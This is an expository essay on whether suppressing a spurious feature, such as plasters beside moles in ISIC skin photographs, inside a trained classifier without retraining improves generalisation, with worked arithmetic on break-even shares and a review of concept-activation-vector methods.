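# Whether Removing a Spurious Feature Without Retraining Can Improve a Model's Generalisation

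## The question and the terms it needs

An image classifier trained on labelled examples can come to rely on something in the picture that has no bearing on the right answer. Photographs of skin lesions are a well-known case. For a public competition in 2019, the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) released 25,331 close-up training photographs in eight diagnostic categories. The largest category is the melanocytic nevus, an ordinary mole, and another is melanoma, a dangerous cancer. Some of the photographs show a brightly coloured plaster next to the lesion. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) report that these plasters appear only beside moles. The neural network they trained on the photographs learned to treat a plaster as a sign of a mole. Such a network may misclassify a melanoma as a harmless mole because there is a plaster next to it.

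One remedy is to clean the photographs and retrain the network, which takes time and requires access to the data. Another, which takes less work, is to keep the trained network and block the plaster's influence inside it. Published results seem to conflict on whether the network then generalises better, meaning that it is right more often on pictures from outside its training data.

### Core features, spurious features and artifacts

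A core feature is a property of the input that is relevant to the right answer wherever people use the model. A skin lesion's outline and pigment are core features. A spurious feature is correlated with the right answer in the training data but may not be elsewhere. An artifact, such as the plaster, is a spurious feature that somebody has identified in a particular dataset. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, collect further examples from earlier research: classifiers that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph, wolves by the snow behind them, and pneumonia by markers that differed between hospitals' X-rays. They also give the usual explanation, which is that when several cues predict the label, networks tend to settle on the one that is easiest to fit. A patch of bright colour,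 for example, is easier to fit than the border of a mole.

Whether a feature is spurious depends on where the model will be used and on what an expert in the field expects it to look at, so it cannot be decided from the pixels alone. Anders and colleagues found that many photographs labelled "swimming trunks" show a man's bare upper body. They count the upper body as an artifact because it should not indicate swimming trunks, even if the two often appear together. Somebody building a search tool for beach photographs might reasonably disagree.

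Artifacts of this sort nearly always appear alongside core features, so an image with a plaster still shows the mole. A backdoor, by contrast, is a pattern that an attacker plants in training images while changing their labels, so that the pattern is the only thing in the image that fits its label. A network trained on images of moles with plasters could learn about both, and what removal can achieve depends largely on how much the network learned about the moles.

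In much of the literature, a model that gives right answers by relying on a spurious feature is called a "Clever Hans predictor", and its behaviour is also known as "shortcut learning". Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic in front of audiences in Germany in the early twentieth century. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was responding to cues that its trainer unknowingly gave through body language.

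### Why a test set from the same source overstates accuracy

Developers estimate how well a model generalises by testing it on examples kept out of training. The 2019 competition has an official test set of 8,238 images, but ISIC lists its diagnoses as not available, so Anders and colleagues split off a tenth of the training images and tested on those. This is ordinary practice, but it has a flaw that more careful splitting cannot fix. Plasters accompany only moles in the full collection, so they also accompany only moles in any tenth taken from it.

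The scale of the effect is easier to see in a different selection of images from ISIC's archive. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, found coloured patches in 8,973 of 19,298 benign images and in none of 2,506 malignant ones. (They take the patches to be colour calibration charts rather than plasters, which doesn't affect the argument.) The rule "patch, therefore benign" is never wrong in this collection, and it classifies 41 percent of all the images without using any information about the lesion. Nauta and colleagues held back a random fifth of the images for testing, which should contain about 1,800 benign images with a patch and cannot contain a malignant one with a patch. Using the rule therefore improves a classifier's test score, and the test cannot show whether the classifier would call a malignant lesion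 benign because of a patch. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are useful*, whose code Nauta and colleagues used to retrieve the images, had already observed that an ordinary network learns to detect the patches.

The same flaw affects decisions made before the final test. Developers usually choose between versions of a model by comparing them on a validation set, which, as Delzer and Bender note, often carries the same spurious correlation. Developers may then keep a version that relies more heavily on the plaster because it looks better. Fraunhofer HHI's *Class Artifact Compensation*, the project page for the method of Anders and colleagues, describes a severe overestimation of the model's ability to generalise.

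Measuring the overestimate requires a second test set in which the artifact no longer helps. *ICON decomposition* (2026) describes one way to get it. The experimenters exclude every skin image that shows a natural microscope-lens artifact, then insert a synthetic one into a chosen share of the melanoma images and train a model on the result. They measure the model's reliance on the artifact as the model's accuracy on test images with the insertions minus its accuracy on the clean test images. They have the clean images because they inserted the artifact themselves. The comparison is harder for a natural artifact, such as the plasters in the ISIC photographs, because nobody has copies that show the same patients without plasters.

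### Aligned, conflicting and artifact-free examples

Nauta and colleagues give two warnings about a classifier that uses the patches. Its reported accuracy is higher than it would be without the patches, and it may misdiagnose a malignant lesion with a patch beside it. These warnings concern different kinds of picture, so it helps to name each kind.

In an aligned example the spurious feature points to the right answer, as with a plaster beside a mole. In a conflicting example it points to a wrong one, as with a plaster beside a melanoma. An artifact-free example does not contain the artifact at all. Researchers often go one step further and sort a test set into groups by combining the label with the presence or absence of the spurious feature. The lowest accuracy in any of these groups is the worst-group accuracy. The following figures are invented, for a test set of 1,000 images:

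| Lesion | Plaster | Kind of example | Images | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Yes | Aligned | 450 | 450 | 100% |
| Benign | No | Artifact-free | 440 | 396 | 90% |
| Malignant | No | Artifact-free | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| Malignant | Yes | Conflicting | 10 | 2 | 20% |

The classifier is right about 918 of the 1,000 images, an average accuracy of 91.8 percent, but its worst-group accuracy is 20 percent. The average barely reflects this because the worst group contains only ten images. If those ten conflicting images were missing, as such images are from the ISIC collections, the classifier would be just as dangerous, but its average accuracy would rise slightly to 92.5 percent and the lowest measurable group accuracy would be 70 percent.

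Some spurious features have no neutral state, which complicates these terms. A photograph always has a background, and if each class goes with one sort of background, every example is either aligned or conflicting and none is artifact-free. Delzer and Bender face this problem with background colour and object size, and arbitrarily label one of the two values of each "feature present". The absence of an artifact can also be informative. In Nauta and colleagues' collection, malignant lesions make up 11 percent of all images but 20 percent of the images without a patch, so a network can learn to treat a missing patch as mild evidence of cancer.

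### Activations, directions and what it means to suppress one

A neural network processes an image in a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes a new list using weights learned in training, and passes the new list on. The numbers a layer produces for an image are the layer's activations for that image. If a layer produces 512 numbers, each image corresponds to a point in a 512-dimensional space, and images that the network processes similarly lie close together.

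A direction in this space is a fixed way of moving through it, such as "raise the first number by 0.6 and the second by 0.8". Every point has a position along any direction, just as every town has a position from south to north. If pictures with a plaster consistently lie further along some direction than comparable pictures without one, that direction represents the plaster in this layer and is called its artifact direction. Researchers commonly fit it from two sets of examples, one with the artifact and one without, and call the result a concept activation vector (CAV).

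Suppressing the artifact means giving every image the same position along the artifact direction. Anders and colleagues do this by projection, which changes an image's activations only along that direction. They set the position to the average for images without the artifact. For example, suppose a layer has two activations, an image has activations (5, 5), and the artifact direction is (0.6, 0.8). The image's position along the direction is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. If images without a plaster have an average position of 2, the projection moves the image back by 5 along the direction, which subtracts 3 from the first activation and 4 from the second and leaves (2, 1). The new position is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. The image's position along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6) is 1 both before and after the projection.

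The next layer then receives (2, 1) instead of (5, 5) and processes it with the same weights as before. The layers that detect the plaster still detect it, and the layers that would have treated it as evidence for "mole" would still do so if the signal reached them. Post-hoc removal is the general name for suppressing a feature in a trained model without changing any learned weights. The original model is the model before removal, and the corrected model is the model after it. Delzer and Bender use "post-hoc" more broadly, for any correction that starts from a trained model, including those that train it further.

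Projection affects every image, with or without a plaster, and it removes whatever lies along the chosen direction. Anders and colleagues call it a strong assumption that all other concepts lie in perpendicular directions. If the plaster's direction is not perpendicular to that of a core feature, such as the reddish tint of irritated skin, the projection also removes part of that feature, a loss termed collateral damage.

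### The claim that set the question

Anders and colleagues named their method Projective Class Artifact Compensation, or P-ClArC. They posted a preprint of their paper in 2019 and revised it in December 2020, and the journal version is dated 2022. In the 2020 revision, after experiments on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, they wrote that P-ClArC "will not lead to an increased generalization performance". They said its strength is that it offers a "fairer estimation" of that performance.

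Anders and colleagues' reason is that the model cannot adapt its weights, so it cannot learn other features to replace the one it has lost. They make the same point about the skin images, where the network cannot shift its strategy towards previously secondary features without further training. They contrast P-ClArC with a companion method, which adds the artifact to examples of other classes and then continues training. The artifact then no longer distinguishes the classes, and the network has to adjust its weights to use something else. They reserve the strict sense of "unlearning" for this companion method and compare projection to a filter.

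The other half of the claim, about fairer estimation, follows from the flaw in the test set. On a held-out tenth of the ISIC images, the original model's score includes moles it classified correctly because of their plasters. The corrected model doesn't use the plasters, so its score on the same images is closer to what the network can do from the lesion alone. Anders and colleagues expect successful unlearning to reduce the measured accuracy, which they distinguish from the true accuracy of generalisation.

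Their reason is sound as an argument about what the network has learned, since projection teaches it nothing new about moles or melanomas. But accuracy also depends on how much weight each learned feature has in the network's answer. If the network can partly recognise a melanoma but a plaster beside it outweighs that evidence, blocking the plaster can correct the answer without further learning. Delzer and Bender give a similar explanation for the case in which an artifact accompanies only one class. They say projection needs no further training there because the faulty model and an ideal one already agree on examples without the artifact. The 2020 paper itself reports higher accuracy on deliberately coloured handwritten digits without retraining, and later work reports similar gains on other data.

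These reports do not contradict the claim, because "generalization performance" means a different accuracy in each. A test set split off from the training data consists largely of aligned and artifact-free examples, while a poisoned test set, into which researchers have inserted the artifact, contains many conflicting ones. Whether removal makes a skin classifier more accurate therefore depends on which patients it is used for. In a clinic that never photographs plasters, every example is artifact-free, and a projection that met its assumptions would change almost nothing. In a clinic that puts a plaster beside every lesion, every image of a melanoma is a conflicting example.

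## Working out in advance what removal can change

In most clinics' photographs, plasters appear beside some lesions but not others. A model with only two features is enough to work out whether removing the spurious feature raises or lowers accuracy there. This model leaves out nearly everything about images and networks, but its numbers are easy to check by hand.

### One core feature and one spurious feature

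Let the label y be +1 for a mole and −1 for a melanoma. The core feature c is a noisy reading of the lesion, normally distributed with mean y and variance 1. The spurious feature s, the plaster, is also +1 or −1, and it equals y with probability r. Given y, c and s are independent. The classifier predicts the sign of c + s.

In an aligned example, s equals y, so the sum has mean 2y. The classifier is wrong only if the noise in c exceeds two standard deviations in the wrong direction, so its accuracy is 97.7 percent. In a conflicting example, s equals −y and cancels the mean of c, leaving only noise, so accuracy is 50.0 percent. Removal sets s to 0 in every example, and the classifier then predicts the sign of c alone. It is wrong when the noise exceeds one standard deviation in the wrong direction, so accuracy is 84.1 percent on both aligned and conflicting examples.

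Theorists have used similar models for some time. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) uses a normally distributed core feature centred on the label. *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized* (2022) makes the spurious feature noisy as well, with a mean that depends on an attribute separate from the label. The model here leaves the noise out of s, which shortens the arithmetic and makes s the easier feature to read. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) finds that a classifier relies increasingly on the spurious feature under the same condition.

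What removal does to overall accuracy depends on the share of aligned examples, r, in the population where someone measures it:

| Share of aligned examples (r) | Original model | Corrected model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 95.3% | 84.1% |
| 0.715 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 73.9% | 84.1% |

The top row could be a test set split off from training data in which 95 percent of the examples are aligned. The original model's accuracy on it is 0.95 × 97.7 + 0.05 × 50.0 = 95.3 percent, and removal lowers this by about eleven points. In the bottom row, s carries no information about the label, and removal raises accuracy by about ten points. Every row uses the same classifier and the same removal, so two teams could both measure correctly and still report opposite effects.

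### The break-even point

Write Aalign and Aconf for the original model's accuracy on aligned and conflicting examples, and A0 for accuracy after removal. The original model's overall accuracy is r × Aalign + (1 − r) × Aconf, and the corrected model's is A0. Setting the two equal and solving for r gives

break-even r = (A0 − Aconf) / (Aalign − Aconf).

For the small model, the break-even share of aligned examples is (84.1 − 50.0) / (97.7 − 50.0) = 0.715. Removal raises accuracy when the share is below 0.715 and lowers it when the share is above.

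The formula assumes that A0 is the same in both groups. This holds in the small model, because without s aligned and conflicting examples are indistinguishable and both labels are equally hard to predict. Real data often violate the assumption, so it is safer to work with the accuracy that removal loses on aligned examples and the accuracy it gains on conflicting ones. Removal raises overall accuracy when the ratio of conflicting to aligned examples exceeds the loss divided by the gain. In the small model the loss is 13.6 points and the gain is 34.1, so removal helps once there are more than about two conflicting examples for every five aligned ones. Artifact-free examples do not enter the calculation, for reasons given below.

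The invented skin classifier, tested on 1,000 lesions, is a case where the groups differ. Suppose that removing the plaster feature makes it as accurate on lesions with a plaster as it already was on those without one, which was 90 percent for benign lesions and 70 percent for malignant ones. It now gets 45 of the 450 benign lesions with a plaster wrong, instead of none, and seven of the ten malignant lesions with a plaster right, instead of two. Average accuracy falls from 91.8 to 87.8 percent, while worst-group accuracy rises from 20 to 70 percent. With 450 benign lesions with a plaster, the test set would need more than 90 malignant ones with a plaster for average accuracy to rise, because accuracy falls by 10 points on the benign group and rises by 50 on the malignant group.

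*Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023) reports group accuracies that can be used in the same calculation. It varies the link between label and spurious feature in the training data, on a scale where 0.5 means no link. At 0.9, ordinary training gives about 88.8 percent accuracy on aligned examples and 70.0 percent on conflicting ones. Removing the spurious concept from the network's activations changes these to 83.8 and 82.1 percent. The loss of five points and gain of twelve put the break-even point at about 0.71. The formula with a single A0 gives 0.69, so the difference between groups matters little here. When the training link is only 0.6, removal changes little, and average accuracy rises from 83.2 to 83.4 percent. These figures illustrate the arithmetic, which is the same for any classifier that uses the cleaned activations,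 but they are not evidence about classifiers whose weights stay frozen.

The break-even point also depends on how heavily the model relies on the artifact. Suppose the classifier predicts the sign of c + b × s, where b is the weight on the spurious feature. The break-even point is 0.62 when b = 0.5 and 0.81 when b = 2. So the more a model relies on the artifact, the more populations removal helps in, provided that the model also uses the core feature. If it gave c no weight, its predictions after removal would be no better than chance.

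The amount of noise in the core feature matters just as much. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) focuses on a standard case in which core features predict the training labels perfectly and spurious features predict them imperfectly. A model that has fully learned such core features loses no accuracy on aligned examples when the spurious feature is removed. Its break-even point is 1, so removal cannot lower its accuracy in any population.

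Coloured handwritten digits come close to this case. Anders and colleagues trained networks on digits in which a distinctive colour marked a fifth of the examples of one class. On a test set with the same colouring, the networks scored only about 0.02 percent better than on uncoloured digits, so ideal removal would have barely lowered their scores on that set. When every test digit had the colour, some networks fell to about 10 percent, so ideal removal could have raised their scores a great deal.

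Skin lesions are harder to tell apart than digits, and there the loss can be large. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, collect two explanations from earlier work for why accuracy drops when a spurious feature goes. One is that the core features are too noisy or not expressive enough to do the job alone, and the other is that the removal damages the core features. The small model contains only the noise. (Khani and Liang add a third explanation, which concerns models trained without the feature.)

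### Why artifact-free examples should stay as they are

A developer can estimate every accuracy in the formula before removing anything. Aalign and Aconf are group accuracies of the original model, although measuring Aconf requires some conflicting examples. A0 is roughly the original model's accuracy on artifact-free examples, measured separately for each label if the labels differ in difficulty. This estimate of A0 works because an ideal removal gives an image with a plaster the activations it would have had without one, and leaves other images unchanged.

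The second half of that claim follows from the formula for projection, which replaces an image's activations x by

x + (v·z − v·x) v,

where v is the artifact direction, scaled to length 1, z is the average of the activations of artifact-free examples, and v·x is the image's position along v. If an artifact-free image already sits at position v·z, the bracket is zero, and neither the activations nor the prediction change. Anders and colleagues obtain this result by assuming that artifact-free images do not vary along v at all. Real images vary a little, which is why they claim only that such images stay approximately unchanged.

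An ideal removal therefore leaves accuracy unchanged on a test set of only artifact-free images, so that test set cannot show whether the removal worked. If accuracy on those images changes, the removal was not ideal. For example, the estimated direction may have been wrong, or a core feature may have shared that direction.

After projection, the model also still makes its original mistakes on artifact-free images. In a two-class illustration, Anders and colleagues show that training with an artifact in one class tilts the boundary between the classes. After projection the boundary no longer depends on the artifact, but it lies closer to the class that had the artifact. Setting z to the average of all that class's examples, with and without the artifact, would move the boundary back towards the middle, but it would also change the predictions on artifact-free examples, which Anders and colleagues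 wanted to avoid.

The choice of z matters more when the absence of the artifact is also informative. In the small model, s = +1 can stand for "plaster" and s = −1 for "no plaster". Setting s to 0 for every image gives 84.1 percent accuracy. Setting it to −1 gives 97.7 percent on melanomas and 50.0 percent on moles, which averages 73.9 percent if there are equally many of each. Both settings stop the classifier from telling which images had a plaster, but setting s to −1 also biases it towards melanoma on every image. A network that has learned to treat a missing patch as mild evidence of cancer could show the same bias once the patches are removed.

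### What removal cannot add

Suppose there is a second core feature, c2, also with mean y and variance 1, whose noise is independent of the noise in c. For example, c might reflect a lesion's outline and c2 its pigment. The original model gives c2 no weight. A retrained classifier that used both features would predict the sign of c + c2. This sum has mean 2y and variance 2, so its mean is about 1.41 standard deviations from zero and the classifier's accuracy is 92.1 percent. The corrected model still predicts the sign of c and gets 84.1 percent. A more precise artifact direction would not close this eight-point gap, because the gap comes from ignoring c2.

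Experiments give reason to expect core features to go underused in this way. *Complexity Matters* (2024) measured how many passes through the training data a network needs to learn a core feature when a spurious one is present. The simpler the spurious feature and the stronger its correlation with the label, the slower the network learned the core feature. It also found that separate sub-networks learn the two features. If training ends early, the core feature's sub-network may be poorly developed, and blocking the other sub-network does not develop it further.

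The earlier layers of a network may compute c2 even if the final layer ignores it and it has no influence on the answer. *Complexity Matters* tests for this by refitting only the last layer on data in which all groups are equally large and checking how well the result tracks the core feature. Whether c2 is ignored or never computed affects how much retraining is necessary, but post-hoc removal leaves it unused in either case.

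In networks with nonlinear layers, a strong artifact signal might block a core feature that the network would otherwise use. Removing the signal would then let the network use that feature. But the network already uses it on artifact-free images, where nothing blocks it, so accuracy on those images is still a good guide to what removal can achieve.

*Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reaches a compatible result from theory. It considers features that are strongly correlated during training but uncorrelated at test time, and it defines relevant features as those relevant to a superclass, a broader category that contains the classes to be predicted. The strategy with the best worst-case performance is to discard irrelevant features, however well they predicted the training labels, and to use as diverse a set of relevant ones as possible.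 Post-hoc removal can discard the irrelevant features, but getting the model to use a wider set of relevant ones requires new training.

"Generalisation" can mean accuracy on a population where the link between artifact and label is broken, or it can mean the model's use of core features. Removal can raise that accuracy, as it does from 73.9 to 84.1 percent at r = 0.5, but it cannot extend the use of core features. The claim by Anders and colleagues that projection will not improve generalisation therefore holds for the use of core features, but in the small model it is false for accuracy on every population below the break-even point.

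Even successful retraining can look like a failure on the usual test set. At r = 0.95 the retrained model scores 92.1 percent, below the original's 95.3. At r = 0.5 it still scores 92.1, but the original drops to 73.9. The corrected model scores 84.1 at both values of r.

### When the feature goes on predicting the label

Nothing so far shows that the link between plasters and moles will break. The share of 0.95 may result from how the photographs were collected, or it may also hold in the clinic that will use the model. Suppose the doctors there put plasters only beside lesions they have already judged harmless, and that they are usually right. Plasters will then still predict moles, and removing the feature will increase errors. In the small model, errors rise from 47 to 159 per thousand patients.

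Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022) argue in *Beyond Invariance* for keeping such features, which they compare to the prevalence of a disease. A doctor who knows that a condition is rare in a patient's group should trust a positive test less, and a feature that reveals an image's background similarly helps a classifier when the image is ambiguous. They object to using the feature in the same way everywhere.

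In the small model, the best classifier adds the evidence from c and s. Measured in log-odds, the evidence for y = +1 is 2c from c and s × ln(r / (1 − r)) from s. Halving the sum gives the form c + b × s, so the best weight b is half of ln(r / (1 − r)), with r taken from the place where the model is used.

| r where the model is used | Original (b = 1) | Corrected (b = 0) | Best weight b | Accuracy at best weight |
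|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 95.3% | 84.1% | 1.47 | 96.0% |
| 0.715 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 0.46 | 86.5% |
| 0.5 | 73.9% | 84.1% | 0 | 84.1% |
| 0.1 | 54.8% | 84.1% | −1.10 | 93.0% |

Complete removal is the best choice only at r = 0.5. At the break-even point, where the original and corrected models tie, a classifier with about half the original weight on s would beat both. At r = 0.1 the plaster is a good indicator of melanoma, and the best classifier uses it as one. Someone who knew r could get part of this benefit in a trained model by shrinking an image's displacement along the artifact direction instead of cancelling it.

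Sun and colleagues found the same pattern on real images. In one experiment, they used CheXpert chest X-rays, with fluid around the lungs as the diagnosis and the patient's sex as the spurious feature. They trained models on data with a strong link between the two and tested them on 21 populations, ranging from a strong link in the same direction to a strong link in the opposite direction. Ordinary models got steadily worse as the population moved away from the training data, while models trained to ignore the link performed about the same on every population. Models adapted to each population matched the models trained to ignore the link when sex and diagnosis were unrelated, and outperformed them by more as the link grew stronger in either direction.

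The method estimates the new proportions from unlabelled images, so it needs no new diagnoses. The model has to predict the label and the spurious feature together, which requires training examples labelled for the spurious feature. For each combination of the two, the method divides the predicted probability by that combination's share of the training data and multiplies it by its estimated share of the new population. This assumes that images with a given combination look the same everywhere. The adapted model does not always do better than the ordinary one. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments, it averaged 85.0 percent, against 88.0 percent for the ordinary model.

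Eastwood and colleagues (2023) prove in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* that, under certain conditions, a developer can relearn how a spurious feature relates to the label in a new setting without any labelled examples from it. The core feature must carry some information about the label, and its relation to the label must be the same everywhere. The core and spurious features must also be independent given the label. The developer can then use predictions from the core feature as provisional labels and correct for how often they are wrong.

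In one synthetic experiment by Eastwood and colleagues, the core feature agrees with the label 75 percent of the time. The spurious feature agrees with it 95 and 70 percent of the time in the two training sets, but only 10 percent of the time in the test set. Provisional labels drawn at random with the core feature's probabilities are right 62.5 percent of the time. Among test examples whose spurious feature is +1, about 40 percent receive the provisional label +1. The correction gives (0.40 + 0.625 − 1) / (0.625 + 0.625 − 1) = 0.10, which is the true share of positive labels among those examples. Ordinary training scored 9.9 percent on the test set, a method that uses only stable features scored 74.9, and their method scored 89.2. The highest possible score was 90.

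Eastwood and colleagues say that perhaps the greatest obstacle in practice is the need for a predictor that is both stable and calibrated. A predictor is calibrated if its reported probabilities match the observed frequencies. A corrected model is a natural candidate because it no longer uses the artifact, but projection does not guarantee calibration. The gains also vary. On the medical dataset Camelyon17, they found that all the methods they compared did about equally well after proper tuning.

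Uncertainty about r does not by itself justify removing a predictive feature, though arguments for removal often start there. The original model's overall accuracy is linear in r, so somebody who cares only about the expected number of errors should compare their expected r with the break-even point and ignore the spread. Uncertainty matters to somebody who wants protection against bad cases, because the original model's accuracy can fall to 50 percent if every example is conflicting, while the corrected model's stays at 84.1 percent.

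A stronger argument is that some errors are worse than others. For the invented skin classifier, removal produced 45 new false alarms on benign lesions and caught five more cancers. Anyone who considers a missed cancer more than nine times as bad as a false alarm should prefer the corrected model, even though its average accuracy is four points lower. The classifier's purpose also matters. If the plaster predicts moles because a doctor has already judged the lesion harmless, a classifier that relies on the plaster is partly repeating the doctor's opinion. That may be fine for sorting photographs, but it makes the classifier less useful as a second opinion.

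If the feature reveals something about the patient, fairness may rule out using it. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that some standards of equal treatment forbid relying on such features. They reply that these standards are often meant to make models work well across different populations, which adaptation can also achieve. This does not address objections to the different treatment itself, regardless of its effect on accuracy.

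In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from one Boston collection and tested them on X-rays from five others. Among models with acceptable accuracy, they compared ways of choosing the one that would be fairest at new sites, meaning that its error rates differed least between groups of patients. Choosing the model whose internal features held the least information about age, sex and race worked better than choosing the model that was fairest on the original data. This supports leaving the information out, although the models differed because of their training, and the researchers did not edit them afterwards.

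Yang and colleagues nevertheless do not recommend removing such information in every case. Sex, for example, is a causal factor in breast cancer, so they would want a model's reliance on it to match its true causal effect. For attributes that affect disease only indirectly, as race may through socioeconomic status, they leave the decision to whoever deploys the model. The deployer can at least use the formula to calculate how the decision would change the number of errors. In the small model, ignoring the feature adds 112 errors per thousand patients at r = 0.95 and none at r = 0.715.

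## Locating the artifact inside the model and removing it

In the small model the spurious feature was a separate number, s, so removing it meant setting s to 0. In a trained network nobody knows at first which feature is spurious, or which direction in the activations represents it. A developer has to find a candidate artifact, fit its direction from examples and choose a layer before removing anything. The most harmful mistake happens in fitting the direction, and can turn a network that treats plasters as evidence of a mole into one that treats them as evidence of melanoma.

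### Finding candidates in the model's explanations

Anders and colleagues look for artifacts with Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups the images of a class by how the network recognised them. SpRAy starts from a heatmap for each image, showing how much each pixel contributed to the class score. They compute the heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the score to the pixels, dividing the score at each layer among that layer's inputs according to their contributions.

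SpRAy compares the heatmaps in pairs and links each one to its nearest neighbours. It uses these links to compute a few coordinates for each image, placing images with similar heatmaps close together. A standard clustering algorithm then sorts the images into groups. If a network recognises some garbage trucks by a watermark in the bottom left corner, the heatmaps of those images are bright in that corner and the images tend to form their own cluster. Anders and colleagues found this cluster in ImageNet. They also found stoles that the network recognised partly by the heads of the mannequins wearing them.

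ImageNet has 1,000 classes, too many to inspect one by one, so the researchers ranked them by a score that measures how cleanly each class's clusters separate. To check the ranking, they inspected the 20 highest-ranked classes, the 20 lowest and 63 chosen at random. Among the top 20, the score agreed well with their judgement of whether a class contained an artifact. In the other two groups it did little better than chance, so a low score does not show that a class is free of artifacts.

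The coloured digits show the same gap. Ten networks were each trained with a different digit coloured, and SpRAy gave six of them high scores. It gave a score near zero to the network trained with coloured 8s, although that network often classified other digits as 8 when they had the colour. A person still has to interpret even a high score. For swimming trunks, the two clusters that stood out most contained valid pictures of swimming trunks, and the cluster of bare upper bodies ranked third out of 32.

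Searching for unusual activations is simpler because it needs no heatmaps, but it works badly for artifacts of this kind. Anders and colleagues put a small grey patch on a quarter of the aeroplanes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and searched for outliers along the direction in which the activations varied most. The search was barely better than chance at picking out the images with the patch. When they instead planted the patch as a backdoor, on images of other things relabelled "aeroplane", the same search found every patched image. The network processes an aeroplane with a patch much like any other aeroplane, so its activations are not unusual.

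Once a person has confirmed an artifact, the clusters provide a first set of examples with and without it. Another option is to make matching pairs of images that differ only in the artifact. In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) did this for three artifacts in the ISIC photographs: plasters, skin markings and bright reflections. They used heatmaps to cut out each artifact, discarded the bad cuts by hand, and pasted the rest onto 1,000 artifact-free images from the classes in which the artifact normally occurs. They also used FunnyBirds, a set of computer-rendered birds, because they could render the same scene with and without a green box.

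### Fitting the direction

The usual way to fit a concept activation vector is to train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of examples and use its weight vector as the direction. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) argue against this in *Navigating Neural Space* because the weight vector, though best for detecting the artifact, can point well away from the change that the artifact causes.

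Suppose a layer has two activations. A plaster raises the first by 1 and leaves the second alone, so the true artifact direction is (1, 0). Lighting affects both activations equally, and the first also has some independent noise. A good detector subtracts the second activation from the first to cancel the lighting, so its weight vector is (1, −1), which is 45 degrees from the artifact direction. Projecting out the detector's direction changes the plaster's effect from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). Half of the original shift remains in the first activation, and the plaster now also affects the second.

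Pahde and colleagues predict each activation from the artifact label, rather than the label from the activations. With a yes-or-no label, the solution is the average activation of examples with the artifact minus the average of examples without it. They call this a pattern CAV and the classifier's weight vector a filter CAV. In the example, the lighting averages out and the pattern CAV is (1, 0). The pattern CAV also has no regularisation strength to tune, and rescaling an activation distorts the filter CAV but not the pattern CAV. When Pahde and colleagues stretched the artifact's axis by a factor of 1,000 in a toy example, the classifier's weight on that axis shrank in proportion and the filter CAV turned away from the axis.

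Both groups measured how well the fitted directions match the true one. They took pairs of images that differ only in the artifact, computed the change in activations for each pair, and averaged the cosine similarity between that change and the CAV. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular, and a negative value means that the CAV points partly the wrong way. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, a standard image network, Pahde and colleagues found the pattern CAV better aligned on three datasets with planted or rendered concepts, while the filter CAV was better at telling the two sets apart. The figures from Bareeva and colleagues include natural artifacts and two further networks:

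| Network and artifact | Pattern, from pairs | Filter, from pairs | Pattern, from dataset | Filter, from dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, green box (FunnyBirds) | 0.824 | 0.101 | 0.563 | 0.042 |
| ResNet18, reflection (ISIC) | 0.617 | 0.343 | 0.469 | 0.328 |
| ResNet18, plaster (ISIC) | 0.406 | 0.215 | 0.166 | 0.156 |
| VGG16, plaster (ISIC) | 0.588 | 0.132 | 0.482 | 0.235 |
| EfficientNet-B0, plaster (ISIC) | 0.454 | 0.054 | −0.077 | 0.080 |

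The pattern CAV from matched pairs has the best alignment in every row. Part of this advantage comes from how alignment is scored, because the difference of means over matched pairs is the average of the individual changes, and the score measures agreement with changes of the same kind. The score of 0.617 is therefore more informative about the artifact than about the fitting method. Reflections change the activations differently in different images, so probably no single direction would match these changes much better.

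The pattern CAV is less reliable with ordinary dataset examples, which are all most developers have. In EfficientNet-B0, its direction for plasters was slightly worse than useless, and the filter CAV also did better on reflections and skin markings.

These cosines limit how much of a shift projection can remove. Removing the part that lies along v leaves a remainder √(1 − cosine²) times as long as the original shift. That is 57 percent of the original length for an image with a cosine of 0.824, and 91 percent for one with a cosine of 0.406. Much of the remainder may not affect the later layers, and some of it isn't really the artifact, since a green box can also hide the bird's beak, as Bareeva and colleagues point out. Still, projecting out a CAV doesn't guarantee that the artifact is gone from the activations.

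A developer can check what the direction represents. Anders and colleagues cut the network off after the chosen layer, attached the CAV's classifier there and computed heatmaps for its answers, which should be bright on the artifact. They also tried random directions, which made the corrected networks considerably less accurate than the originals. A third check, which tests very little, is to add the CAV to the activations of clean images and confirm that projection restores the right answers. Projection removes whatever anyone adds along that direction, whether or not the direction represents the artifact. Anders and colleagues used this check but recognised the problem, and relied on the heatmaps to establish what the direction represented.

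### Choosing the layer

Simple artifacts separate best in early layers and complex ones in later layers. Anders and colleagues found that the clusters for two simple artifacts, a laptop lid digitally rendered from one fixed angle and a grey border around mountain bikes, were most distinct at the input. Bare upper bodies, which look different in every photograph, separated best at an intermediate layer.

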